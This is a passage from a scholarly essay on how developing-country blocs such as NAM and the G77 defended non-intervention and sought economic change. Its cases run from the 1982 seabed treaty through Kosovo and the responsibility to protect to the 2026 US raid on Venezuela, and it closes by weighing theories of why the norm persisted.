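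It had done so because of the treaty's rules on seabed mining. The treaty created an international authority that would license mining companies and run a mining enterprise of its own. A company had to prospect two sites and leave one for the authority, and it could be required to sell the enterprise its technology. Member governments had to help finance the enterprise's first mine. The conference adopted the treaty in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but most of the industrial countries then stayed out. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified it, enough to bring it into force. Almost all of them were developing countries, so the authority was about to come into being with hardly anyone to pay for it.

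In July 1994 governments therefore rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and the duty to finance the enterprise. They also gave the main industrial countries enough votes on the authority's council to block its decisions. They left the coastal zones unchanged. The United States never joined the treaty, even after the revision, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences for the international seabed under American law.

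### Did poor states want wealth or control?

The best-known explanation of the economic campaign is *Structural Conflict* (1985), by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. He distinguished between trying to win under the existing rules and trying to change them, which he called meta-power. A coffee exporter works within the rules when it bargains for a higher price, and tries to change them when it asks for an international body to set the price.

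Krasner argued that poor states sought new rules because they were vulnerable. A government that depends on one crop can lose much of its income in a bad year, and it has few reserves to cover the loss. Growing rich would solve the problem, but most of these states were decades away from that. They therefore wanted governments rather than markets to decide who got what. On his account, the demand for new rules came from a lack of power, and it would probably fail wherever strong states could reject it.

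In *Stephen Krasner*, a friendly critique, fellow American political scientist Keohane (2010) points out that this argument depends less on raw power than Krasner suggested. Krasner himself accepted that institutions can outlast the balance of power that produced them, partly because they are hard to replace. For example, the United States accepted equal voting in the General Assembly in 1945, when most members voted with Washington, and could not get rid of the rule when they stopped.

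Other scholars gave more weight to ideas. A year before Krasner's book appeared, Craig Murphy traced the programme to arguments in the 1940s over the post-war economic institutions. Vulnerability alone does not explain why Thailand courted investors while Chile expropriated them, since both depended on a few exports.

The debt crisis is also a problem for Krasner's argument. Poor countries had never been more vulnerable than in 1982, yet the campaign for new rules faded. He could reply that they wanted such rules as much as ever but had lost the means to press for them once oil prices weakened and Washington had stopped negotiating. That is plausible, but it means vulnerability explains the content of poor states' demands much better than their timing.

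### Refraining and paying

A simpler explanation is that the campaign for non-intervention asked strong states not to interfere, while the campaign for economic change asked them to pay. A government can respect non-intervention by doing nothing, but to provide aid it has to find the money every year and defend the expense to its voters. In 1970 the Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. Over the following decades they gave about half of that or less on average, and only a handful, such as Sweden and Norway, regularly met the target.

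But not intervening can also be expensive. When oil producers took over foreign concessions in the 1970s, Western companies lost assets worth billions of dollars. Britain and the United States had helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, two years after Iran nationalised British oil. Twenty years later, they let Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia take over their oil industries, mostly through negotiated purchases. Resolution 1803 may have helped by making nationalisation respectable, but the producers also had the wells, and their customers could not do without the oil.

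The coastal zones worked for a similar reason. Peru could send out a patrol boat without waiting for Washington to pass a law, whereas the commodity fund and the seabed enterprise could not start until rich countries acted. Whether the weak states could carry out a demand themselves seems to have mattered more than whether it was costly.

Comparing the political and economic campaigns makes non-intervention look more successful than it was, because violations of it were easier to hide. The bloc won unanimous votes for both non-intervention and more aid, and strong states broke both promises. Published accounts show each year whether donors met their aid targets, but documents on a covert operation may stay secret for decades. Cold War rivalry also helped the political campaign more than the economic one. Both superpowers wanted credit for opposing intervention, but the Soviet Union argued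 that the former colonial powers should pay for development.

Rich countries did sometimes make economic concessions when they needed something in return. In February 1975 the nine members of the European Community signed the Lomé Convention with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The Community opened its markets to most of those states' exports and compensated them when earnings from certain crops fell. Europe wanted secure supplies of raw materials, and the agreement came a year after the oil shock.

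The ozone fund is an even better example. In 1990 rich countries agreed to help developing countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals. They promised $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. They offered more for those two because either could have undone the treaty by using the old chemicals in new refrigerators. Schlesinger calls this negative power, the ability to prevent what others want. Mostly the largest developing countries had it. Chad's vote in the General Assembly counted as much as China's, but rich countries didn't need to pay Chad to protect the ozone layer.

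## Did the norm survive the end of the Cold War?

The bloc could not make strong states enforce non-intervention, just as it could not make them pay for development. In August 1990, strong states for once wanted to enforce it. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August and announced six days later that it had annexed it. Both countries belonged to NAM and the G77.

On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council voted 14 to none to demand an immediate withdrawal. Within a week it had banned trade with Iraq and declared the annexation void. On 29 November it authorised UN members to use "all necessary means" if Iraqi troops had not left by 15 January. An American-led coalition drove the troops out by the end of February 1991.

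NAM members held seven of the Council's fifteen seats. Five of them voted to authorise force, while Cuba and Yemen voted against. The resolution got twelve votes and needed nine, so it would have failed if the five had abstained. The United States then cut most of its aid to Yemen, reportedly about $70 million a year.

Governments can restate a norm by declaring that it still holds and that a state has broken it, or enforce it by reversing the breach or punishing the state responsible. The General Assembly had restated non-intervention after many Cold War invasions, but reversing an invasion usually took a large army. States with such armies used them to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, partly because Kuwait held nearly a tenth of the world's known oil. No state sent an army to drive Indonesia out of East Timor, which it had by then occupied for fifteen years.

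### Kosovo and the "right" to intervene

In the 1990s the Security Council began to authorise force inside countries to protect people from famine or massacre. It did so unanimously for Somalia in December 1992. China and India usually insisted on the consent of the state concerned, but they accepted this intervention because Somalia had no government that could give or refuse consent.

NAM did not oppose all such operations. In April 1994, while Hutu extremists in Rwanda were killing an estimated 500,000 Tutsi, Nigeria circulated a NAM draft to strengthen the small UN force there, while the United States argued for withdrawing the troops. But Fowler notes in *Strong Brand, Weak Norm* that the Rwandan government, whose forces were doing the killing, sat in the NAM caucus. It probably hoped that UN troops would help it against the rebels.

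NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, which it knew Russia would veto. Kosovo was a Serbian province with a mostly Albanian population, where Serbian forces were abusing civilians while fighting armed separatists. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days, until Serbia agreed to withdraw. Two days into the campaign, Russia and India proposed that the Council condemn it. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the draft, which failed by 12 votes to 3. Four other NAM members on the Council (Bahrain, Gabon, the Gambia and Malaysia) voted against it.

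Some NATO governments argued that the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia was legal, but the United States gave no explicit legal justification. A panel of experts later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". For weak states, that judgment was less dangerous than a claim that states had a legal right to intervene, because under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, the law begins to change when states openly claim a new exception and others accept it.

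That September the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, told the General Assembly that it had to find a way to stop atrocities without bypassing the UN. Fowler writes that many developing countries reacted with hostility because NATO's violation of Serbian sovereignty worried them more than the atrocities did. Abdelaziz Bouteflika, by then president of Algeria, described sovereignty as the last defence of countries like his in an unequal world. In 1974 he had rejected that argument from South Africa and kept its delegation out of the Assembly.

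In April 2000 NAM's foreign ministers, meeting in Cartagena, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the UN Charter. The G77's leaders adopted nearly the same sentence at their Havana summit a few days later.

### An exception that African governments wrote themselves

Three months after Havana, African leaders signed the founding act of the African Union. Article 4(g) forbids members to interfere in one another's internal affairs, but Article 4(h) gives the Union itself the right to intervene in a member state, if its assembly of heads of state so decides, in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

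Nearly all these governments belonged to the groups that had just rejected humanitarian intervention. They were more consistent than this suggests, because in Cartagena and Havana they objected to outsiders deciding when their sovereignty lapsed, while under Article 4(h) the decision belongs to a body in which each of them has a vote. They also had recent experience of intervention within Africa, since a West African force had entered Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without the Security Council's authorisation. That intervention makes it hard to accept Fowler's description of Kosovo as the first case of its kind since 1945.

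The African Union has never used Article 4(h). It came closest in December 2015, when Burundi's government was killing opponents. The Union's Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused them. Burundi's president promised to fight the troops as invaders, and the African heads of state dropped the plan the following month. Several of them may have feared a similar intervention over how they treated their own opponents. It is also unsettled whether the Union could legally use the article without the approval of the UN Security Council, which the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional bodies but Article 4(h) does not mention.

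### The responsibility to protect, before and after 2005

To answer Annan, Canada had meanwhile set up a commission chaired by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. In December 2001 it proposed replacing the "right to intervene" with a responsibility to protect. Each state would have to protect its own population, and if it was unwilling or unable to do so, the responsibility would pass to other states. World leaders took up the phrase at a UN summit in September 2005, in paragraphs 138 and 139 of their final text, but changed much of the commission's proposal.

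| | Commission, 2001 | World summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What can justify force | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, under way or feared | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| The state's failure | It is unwilling or unable to protect people | It is "manifestly failing" to protect them |
| Who may authorise force | The Security Council, or if it fails to act, the General Assembly or a regional body | The Security Council |
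| Commitment to act | A responsibility to react, with force as a last resort | States are "prepared" to act, case by case |
| Veto | Permanent members should not use it unless their vital interests are at stake | Not mentioned |
| Further tests for using force | Right intention, proportionate means and a reasonable chance of success | None |

After Somalia, nobody seriously doubted that the Council could authorise force inside a country, so the 2005 text gave it little new power. Fowler concludes that the summit dropped the international responsibility altogether and left sovereignty as a shield against intervention. Fowler is right about the use of force but slightly overstates the case, since paragraph 139 still gives other states a responsibility to help protect people by diplomatic and other peaceful means.

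NAM governments had good reason to be satisfied with the text, because it allowed force only through the Security Council and so could not be used to justify another intervention like the one in Kosovo. The United States had also resisted any duty to act, so the two sides weakened the proposal for different reasons. In return, every government accepted that it could not treat the mass killing of its own people as a purely domestic matter. That was a real concession from states that had spent decades defending domestic jurisdiction, although the permanent members could still veto any action against themselves or their allies.

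### Permission for one war, used for another

In early 2003 the United States and Britain asked the Security Council to back an invasion of Iraq. NAM's summit in Kuala Lumpur that February opposed a war without the Council's approval. Five of the six undecided governments on the Council were NAM members, and despite heavy lobbying the sponsors never found the nine votes they needed. They withdrew the draft resolution and invaded on 20 March. Their lawyers relied partly on the 1990 resolution that had authorised force to free Kuwait, which they claimed was in effect again because Iraq had broken its disarmament obligations. Most other governments disagreed, but the General Assembly did not vote on the invasion.

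Libya was the first country where the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. On 1 March 2011 the General Assembly suspended Libya from the UN Human Rights Council for attacking protesters. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, and on 17 March the Security Council voted 10 to none to authorise "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

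NATO aircraft then helped the rebels until they captured and killed the Libyan ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in October. South Africa complained that it had not voted for a change of government. Western governments replied that civilians would be in danger as long as Gaddafi held power. They may have been right, but by that reasoning any mandate to protect people from their ruler is also a mandate to remove him.

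The Syrian government was killing protesters that same year. On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that only condemned the repression and hinted at later sanctions. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained, and several delegations mentioned Libya.

### Ukraine in the Assembly

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution the next day. The Council then referred the war to an emergency session of the General Assembly, the first time it had done this in forty years. These are some of the votes that followed:

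| Date | What the Assembly did | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Deplored the aggression and demanded withdrawal | 141–5–35 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93–24–58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejected Russia's annexation of four regions | 143–5–35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for Russia to pay reparations | 94–14–73 |
| 23 February 2023 | Again demanded withdrawal | 141–7–32 |
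| 24 February 2025 | Again demanded withdrawal, with the United States voting against | 93–18–65 |

Comparing the first roll call with NAM's membership at the time shows that 75 of its 119 members with a UN vote supported the resolution, four voted against, 28 abstained and 12 did not vote. The share in favour, 63 per cent, was almost exactly the share that had voted for a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1980.

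India, which abstained, called for dialogue. It bought most of its weapons from Russia and still had thousands of students to get out of Ukraine. South Africa objected that the resolution would not help negotiations. Uganda said its neutrality was important because it would soon chair NAM. Other critics asked why Western governments had shown so much less concern about Iraq or the Palestinians. Few of the abstainers defended the invasion. Kenya, which voted for the resolution, gave the clearest argument against the invasion. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, had told the Security Council days earlier that African states had also inherited borders drawn by empires, and had chosen to live with them because the alternative was endless war.

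Between 2022 and 2023, about 140 governments would restate the rule, but only about 93 would support a penalty for breaking it. In February 2025, support for restating the rule also fell to 93 votes. President Trump wanted a quick settlement, and American diplomats had asked Ukraine to withdraw its resolution. Some governments had evidently voted for the earlier resolutions partly because Washington wanted them to.

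### The seizure of Venezuela's president

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States bombed targets in and around Caracas, Venezuela's capital, and its special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. American forces took them to New York to face charges including narco-terrorism and conspiracy to import cocaine. More than 150 aircraft took part, according to *Venezuela* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Venezuelan officials first counted at least 80 dead, including civilians, and later at least 100.

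Since September 2025 American forces had been attacking boats that Washington accused of smuggling drugs, reportedly killing at least 104 people. In December Trump ordered a blockade of oil tankers under American sanctions. After the raid he announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela until it judged a transition safe, and that American companies would repair the oil industry and use some of the profits to repay American losses. He accused Venezuela of seizing American oil and assets, apparently referring to the nationalisations that began in 1976, which Washington had accepted at the time.

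Michael Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Security Council on 5 January that the American action in Venezuela had been a "law enforcement operation" and not a war. O Povo's *Em fala na ONU, Estados Unidos nega guerra e ocupação da Venezuela* (2026) reports that Waltz compared it with the capture of Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989. He also argued that Maduro was not a head of state, because more than 50 countries had rejected Maduro's claim to have won the 2024 election.

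South Africa's delegate replied that no state may arrest people on another's territory without its consent, whatever they have done. The objection seems decisive, because if an indictment were enough, any government could charge a foreign ruler in its own courts and send soldiers to seize him. The United States still presented the raid as lawful and claimed no general right to remove foreign governments. But Waltz also said that the United States would not let its rivals use the Western Hemisphere as a base, which was close to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 claim that it could police the region.

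### A strong statement and no vote

Uganda's ambassador, Adonia Ayebare, spoke for NAM at the same meeting. He said the movement's Coordinating Bureau "categorically condemns the act of aggression perpetrated by the United States". The Bureau called the attack an act of war, demanded that those responsible be held accountable, and insisted on the immunity of heads of state (Kabayo, 2026, *Uganda, NAM States condemn U.S attacks on Venezuela at UN Security Council*). Immunity for heads of state protects rulers more obviously than it protects their people.

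NAM's members were much less united than the statement. Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* gives excerpts from their speeches:

- Colombia, Chile, South Africa, Cuba and Iran condemned the United States by name.
- Nicaragua supported the call for Maduro's release and recalled every UN member's duty to respect international law.
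- Pakistan warned that unilateral military action sets dangerous precedents.
- Panama reaffirmed non-intervention but stressed that Venezuela's rulers had ignored the will of its people.
- Liberia, which also spoke for Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, asked all sides for restraint.
- Trinidad and Tobago, a few miles off the Venezuelan coast, backed American efforts against organised crime in the region.

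Outside NAM, Brazil and Mexico condemned the attack, while Argentina and Paraguay welcomed Maduro's removal. All four are developing countries, and all but Mexico belong to the G77. The G77 does not appear to have taken a position. Uruguay, its chair for 2026, joined Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Spain in a joint statement rejecting the attack, but signed only for itself.

Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) compares this with Panama. In 1989 seven NAM members on the Council proposed a resolution condemning the invasion. Three permanent members vetoed it, and the General Assembly then passed a similar one. NAM members again held seven Council seats in January 2026. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, wrote on the day of the raid that the UN Charter "is not optional", but by 1 February no government had proposed a text in the Council or taken the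 matter to the Assembly.

NAM members had an easier way to get a General Assembly debate than in 1989. Under a rule adopted in April 2022, the Assembly must meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. A draft resolution counts as vetoed only if it would otherwise have passed, which takes nine votes. The seven NAM members on the Council, China and Russia would have made exactly nine. If all nine had voted for a resolution on the raid and it had been vetoed, the Assembly's 193 members would automatically have met to debate the raid.

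The General Assembly usually waits for the Security Council to deadlock before it acts. In *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations*, Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse (2026) examined 46 cases since 1950 and found that in 34 of them the Assembly acted after a veto or the expectation of one. They also concluded that its responses have not declined over time. But they chose only conflicts on which the Assembly had passed resolutions, so their study can't show how often it passed none.

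Security Council Report suggests why nobody came forward. China and Russia were unlikely to act without a request from Venezuela, whose new government was trying to get along with Washington. Trump had threatened Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, but the two spoke by telephone on 8 January and Trump invited him to the White House. European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine. They were weighing that support against the Charter, much as they had often criticised India for doing with its Russian weapons.

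In 1980 NAM could not agree to criticise the Soviet Union clearly over Afghanistan, but most of its members voted against Moscow in the General Assembly. In 2026 NAM's Coordinating Bureau issued a far stronger statement, but it did not record each government's position, and there was no vote. Some of the governments that let the Bureau speak for them would probably have abstained in a roll call, which would have shown Washington whom to reward or punish.

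### What became of Venezuela

Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president and at first called for his release. By September she was sitting in the General Assembly hall while Trump described Maduro's capture and praised what he called the largest oil deal in history, according to *Trump Highlights Maduro's Capture and Historic Oil Deal at the United Nations* (Ramirez, 2026). In her speech that week, she promised elections at the "right moment".

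Venezuelans had gained little freedom. Days after the raid, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect noted in its *Statement on the Recent Developments in Venezuela* (2026) that the institutions responsible for crimes against humanity were still in place. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted to keep Venezuela under investigation, with more support than at any time since 2019. In an opposition newspaper article, *Aún sin Maduro el régimen venezolano seguirá bajo escrutinio internacional*, Bracho (2026) describes the machinery of repression as intact. The raid had given Washington a cooperative government but had not changed the regime that Washington used to justify it.

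### Iran and Cuba

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran with the stated aim of toppling its government, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Iran/United States/Israel* (2026). The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and others. Cuba condemned the attack the same day and called on the General Assembly to mobilise other governments.

The bloc found it harder to respond than it had over Venezuela, because Iran retaliated by striking eight fellow NAM members: Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. On 4 March, the foreign ministers of ASEAN (2026) said that Israel and the United States had started the fighting, but they expressed only "serious concern" and mentioned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in the same sentence. NAM had expressed deep concern about threats of force against Iran,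 in milder language than it used on Venezuela (Iran News, *Non-Aligned Movement underlines need for dialogue and de-escalation in ME*).

The economist Jeffrey Sachs told the Security Council in January 2026 that the United States had bombed seven countries in the previous year, none with the Council's approval (Sachs (2026), in *Briefing of the UN Security Council on Venezuela January 5, 2026*). His count overstates the breaches of non-intervention because it includes Somalia and Nigeria, whose governments were cooperating with the United States against armed groups.

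Early in 2026 Washington put economic pressure on Cuba, announcing measures to cut off the island's fuel and punish countries that traded with it. NAM called this a flagrant violation of the Charter in a communiqué of 3 February, which Brasil 247's *Movimento dos Não Alinhados faz apelo por fim do bloqueio dos EUA* prints in full. The penalties on third countries come closest to what the old ban on coercion prohibited, because they went beyond a state's usual freedom to choose its own trading partners and were meant to control other countries' choices.

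### The anniversary in Belgrade

On 1 September 2026, more than 30 delegations met in Belgrade to mark 65 years since NAM's first summit. They reaffirmed sovereign equality and respect for international law. In a speech published by allAfrica, Algeria's president, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, argued that sovereignty is indivisible and that nobody can apply the law selectively. He reminded the members that they represented more than 120 countries, about four times the number of delegations present. Xinhua's *Belgrade meeting marks 65th anniversary of Non-Aligned Movement* (2026) reports that Ghana's president, John Mahama, urged them to turn their numbers into concrete diplomatic results.

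The Group of 77's ministers met in New York later that month, in the same week as Trump's speech about Caracas. The opening paragraphs of their declaration restate non-interference and refer to "current geo-political tensions", but do not mention Venezuela, Iran or any intervening state. These omissions made the text easy for both Argentina and Cuba to accept.

In October the members could vote on a specific case, the American embargo on Cuba. The General Assembly has called on the United States to end it every year since 1992. The resolution passed by 187 to 2 in 2024, with one abstention, and by 165 to 7 in 2025, with 12 abstentions, after strong American lobbying. NAM again spoke for Cuba on 27 October 2026. The resolution passed the next day, but support had fallen sharply, according to La Verdad's *Venezuela no participa en la votación de la ONU contra el embargo* (2026). Venezuela,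 one of Cuba's closest allies until January, did not take part.

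## Was it the bloc that kept the norm alive?

For decades, weak states used their majority in the General Assembly to restate non-intervention, and in that time states almost stopped annexing one another. The bloc may deserve some credit, but strong states may also have lost interest in conquest for their own reasons. The five main explanations of why the rule lasted differ most over how much the weak states' votes mattered.

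### Numbers and argument

The explanation most favourable to the bloc is that a majority can change what governments regard as normal. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the spread of a norm, or standard of appropriate behaviour. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have agreed, others follow quickly, even if nobody at home is pressing them to. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Votes for women spread this way. Twenty states had introduced them by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign began, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

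The rush to adopt a norm rarely starts before about a third of all states have accepted it, and it matters which states they are. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state. A ban on land mines needed the support of Britain and France, which made them, more than that of countries that had never owned any. By the same reasoning, non-intervention needs the support of states that are able to intervene. Once they have endorsed the rule, others can hold them to it. Governments may then comply because they want other governments' approval, or because their own citizens notice what foreigners think of the government.

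In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Amitav Acharya argues that weak states make their own rules when great powers neglect or abuse them. He objects to the idea that norms mostly spread from the West to everyone else. His main example is Bandung, where delegates warned against defence pacts that served a great power's interests. Acharya thinks this warning helped discredit SEATO, an American-led alliance that only two South-East Asian states joined and that dissolved in 1977.

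The political theorist Adom Getachew sets a higher standard for success in *Worldmaking after Empire*, arguing that leaders such as Nkrumah and Nyerere wanted to remake an unequal world order, not just enter it. They tried to do so through a right to self-determination at the UN, regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, and the New International Economic Order. Wach's review quotes the book's claim that the right to self-determination made "non-domination" a central idea of the order after empire. A people is free from domination only if nobody else has the power to interfere at will, so a small state that a strong neighbour happens to leave alone is not yet free. By this standard, the bloc won only one of its three campaigns, the one for self-determination. The West Indies Federation lasted only from 1958 to 1962, and the economic programme collapsed in the 1980s.

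### States that live by courtesy

Robert Jackson gives recognition more weight than votes. In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, Jackson (1987) describes many former colonies as "independent largely by international courtesy". In his terms, they have negative sovereignty, a legal right to be left alone, but little positive sovereignty, the ability to govern. He developed the argument in his book *Quasi-States* (1990).

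Somalia is an extreme example. It had no effective central government for about twenty years after 1991, yet it kept its borders and its UN membership. Somaliland, in the north-west, has governed itself since 1991, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. The contrast suggests that a state's survival does not depend on its ability to govern.

In a footnote, Jackson distinguishes entitlement, the right to exist as a state, from empowerment, what states do with that right. The bloc's campaigns were a form of empowerment. A colony had to become a recognised state before it could vote, so the bloc was partly a product of the rule it later defended. Jackson concluded, against theories that explain everything by power, that law and morality can sometimes work independently of it. His conclusion leaves open why strong states follow the rule at all.

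### Rivalry, cost and hypocrisy

A third explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union protected weak states by competing with each other. Each wanted the new states' votes and had reason to oppose the other's interventions. The best case is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal by 64 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions. African and Asian states were then only about a third of the members. But President Eisenhower feared that supporting the invasion would drive them towards Moscow, and he put pressure on the pound until Britain gave in.

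Rivalry gave much less protection in a superpower's own neighbourhood. Krasner (2001) observes in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* that great powers have rarely imposed a government where a major rival objected, because even a weak target could then get outside help. They imposed governments where rivals stayed away, as the United States did in Central America and the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in the same weeks as the Suez crisis, and the Assembly's resolutions had no effect on them.

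The fourth explanation gives the norm little role. Conquest may have become unprofitable, because a modern economy depends on skilled people who can leave or refuse to cooperate, and trade gives access to foreign resources without the cost of an occupation. Nuclear weapons made any war that might draw in a superpower more dangerous. The United States, the strongest state, also preferred fixed borders. In August 1941, before it entered the Second World War, it joined Britain in the Atlantic Charter, which renounced territorial gains. The economic part is disputed. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless occupiers such as Nazi Germany had extracted a great deal from industrial countries.

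Krasner's own explanation is "organized hypocrisy", a term he took from the Swedish scholar Nils Brunsson. Leaders answer to audiences that want different things, so they affirm a rule to one audience and break it to satisfy another. Nobody in the international system has the authority to stop them. Krasner allows that leaders may be sincere, since a government can support both non-intervention and human rights and then find that it cannot respect both. But when principles and interests conflict, he expects leaders to follow their interests most of the time.

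These explanations differ most clearly over what would weaken the rule:

| Explanation | When the rule should weaken |
|---|---|
| Numbers and argument | The bloc splits or stops objecting |
| Recognition | Governments accept conquests, or again require new states to prove that they can govern |
| Rivalry | One great power no longer faces a serious rival |
| Interest | Conquest becomes cheap or profitable, or the strongest state stops caring about borders |
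| Organized hypocrisy | Breaches follow power and opportunity, while leaders keep affirming the rule |

### Stable borders and secret coups

The decline of conquest began too early for the bloc to have caused it. No widely recognised state seems to have been eliminated by force between 1946 and 1974, and African and Asian states did not have a majority in the General Assembly until 1961. The UN Charter, the recent memory of a world war and American policy are more likely causes of the decline before 1961.

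By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, even non-intervention may have had enough support before the bloc existed. They count twenty states as about a third of the world's states in 1930, and twenty-one American republics signed the protocol of 1936. But the United States was the only critical state among them. Britain withheld its support until 1970, when the new majority got it to join a consensus.

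The interest explanation fits the early years well, but it fits less well after 1960, when dozens of states appeared that a neighbour could easily have taken. The Gambia had no army at independence in 1965, and Senegal surrounds it on every side except the coast. Senegalese troops did enter in 1981, but the Gambian president had invited them to put down a coup, and the country kept its independence. Jackson notes that nearly all foreign interventions in independent black Africa had been invited in some way. However, African governments had agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they inherited, and most of them feared for their own. This gave them a direct interest in the rule, so interest and norm are hard to separate here.

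Covert interference is the strongest evidence for organized hypocrisy. The United States voted for resolution 2131 during decades in which it secretly tried dozens of times to change other countries' governments. The rule plainly did not stop it, but the secrecy still has to be explained, because it had large disadvantages. An ISSF discussion of Lindsey O'Rourke's book summarises her view that American leaders chose covert action by weighing costs, stakes and the chance of success. Yet most covert attempts failed, and War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* reports from the same book that most did not stay secret.

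Michael Poznansky's argument that leaders hid interventions because of the rule would explain this. In Lawfare, he adds that they did so even when secrecy put the mission at risk. If he is right, the rule changed how the United States intervened much more than how often. But leaders could also have kept interventions secret because they were overconfident or worried about Congress.

None of the five explanations was designed to explain why borders became safer while governments did not. The interest explanation can account for the difference, since bribing officers costs less than occupying a country. Finnemore and Sikkink report another possibility from earlier research, that clear and specific norms work better than vague ones. A moved border is visible on a map, whereas the Assembly never defined what counts as coercion. The bloc was partly responsible for that vagueness, because a nearly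 unanimous vote required vague wording.

### What the economic defeat rules out

Repeated votes by a large majority and a well-developed argument cannot have been enough to create a binding standard. The developing countries had both in their economic campaign, and they did not win it. More states voted for their economic charter than for resolution 2131, in the same forum.

The explanation may still hold in a narrower form. The critical states for the economic programme were the rich ones, and they voted against the parts that would have cost them money, or recorded objections to them. The critical states for non-intervention signed up to it. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the “weak” and international organizations*, describe institutions as partly a bargain, in which the strong accept some limits and the weak accept rules that let the strong get what they want without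 open force. They do not consider such bargains inherently advantageous to the weak. Non-intervention benefited both superpowers, since each could use it to embarrass the other, whereas the economic charter offered rich countries very little in return for what they would have to give up.

Jackson's explanation also fits this defeat. Other governments give up almost nothing by recognising a state, and a state's right to exist does not entitle it to a better price for copper. Poor states therefore received legal equality without the means to use it. According to Snidal and colleagues, more than three quarters of states still have economies less than a hundredth the size of the American one.

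### When one superpower was left

Borders stayed fixed after the Cold War ended, so they did not depend on rivalry between the superpowers. If that rivalry had been protecting weak states, the 1990s should have been dangerous for them. But no state took and kept a large piece of another's territory between the late 1970s and 2014, and the rate of American military interventions per state hardly changed.

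Earlier history also fits this explanation poorly. Before 1945, buffer states between two rivals were the most likely to disappear. Rivals can agree to divide a weak state, as Germany and the Soviet Union did with Poland in 1939. Cold War rivalry gave the superpowers a motive for many of their coups and election payments. Rivalry probably helped weak states when the rivals competed for their goodwill, and harmed them when the rivals competed to control them.

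The end of Cold War rivalry did make other kinds of pressure easier. Krasner argues that the Soviet collapse left rich market economies freer to attach demanding conditions to their loans. The 1990 treaty founding the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development committed it to the rule of law, human rights and market economics. A government that disliked such terms could no longer turn to Moscow for better ones. Krasner admits that many borrowers signed voluntarily, so this was more a loss of bargaining power than a series of interventions.

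The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the hardest case for the view that the rule worked through shame. Responsible Statecraft (2021) points out in its review of Poznansky's book that his argument implies the Bush administration would have tried to overthrow Saddam Hussein covertly, because the Security Council had not authorised a war. Instead it invaded openly, with a legal argument that most governments rejected. With no rival able to impose serious consequences, a determined president could invade without secrecy or a convincing excuse.

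### Caracas

The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 fits parts of several explanations. Venezuela lost its president but kept its borders and its UN seat, as Jackson would expect. The interest explanation also fits, since Washington got an oil deal without having to govern the country. Krasner's point about neighbourhoods applies too, because neither China nor Russia was willing to do much for a government in the Caribbean.

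The American ambassador still described the raid as law enforcement. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, because a government need not justify conduct that nobody thinks is wrong. Their example is the American defence of land mines in South Korea. They treat the norm's effect on behaviour as a separate question, and the norm did not prevent the raid in Caracas. President Trump also said openly that the United States would "run" Venezuela, which is less hypocritical than one would expect from Krasner's explanation. If leaders stop pretending to respect the norm, weak states can no longer embarrass them by exposing the pretence.

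The explanation based on numbers fits this case worst. The developing countries still had their majority and condemned the raid through NAM, but within the first month none of them had put a resolution to the Assembly. Julia Morse and Bridget Coggins, whose work Snidal and colleagues summarise, found that small states miss Assembly votes when a great power is likely to punish them for voting against it. Not proposing a vote protects every state in the same way, but a majority whose members are afraid to vote can't use its numbers to shame anyone.

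One raid does not settle the matter. The United States also invaded Panama in 1989, and that did not end the rule. Venezuela's new government did not ask for help, and it is difficult to defend a victim that is negotiating with the intruder.

### What small states had in the League

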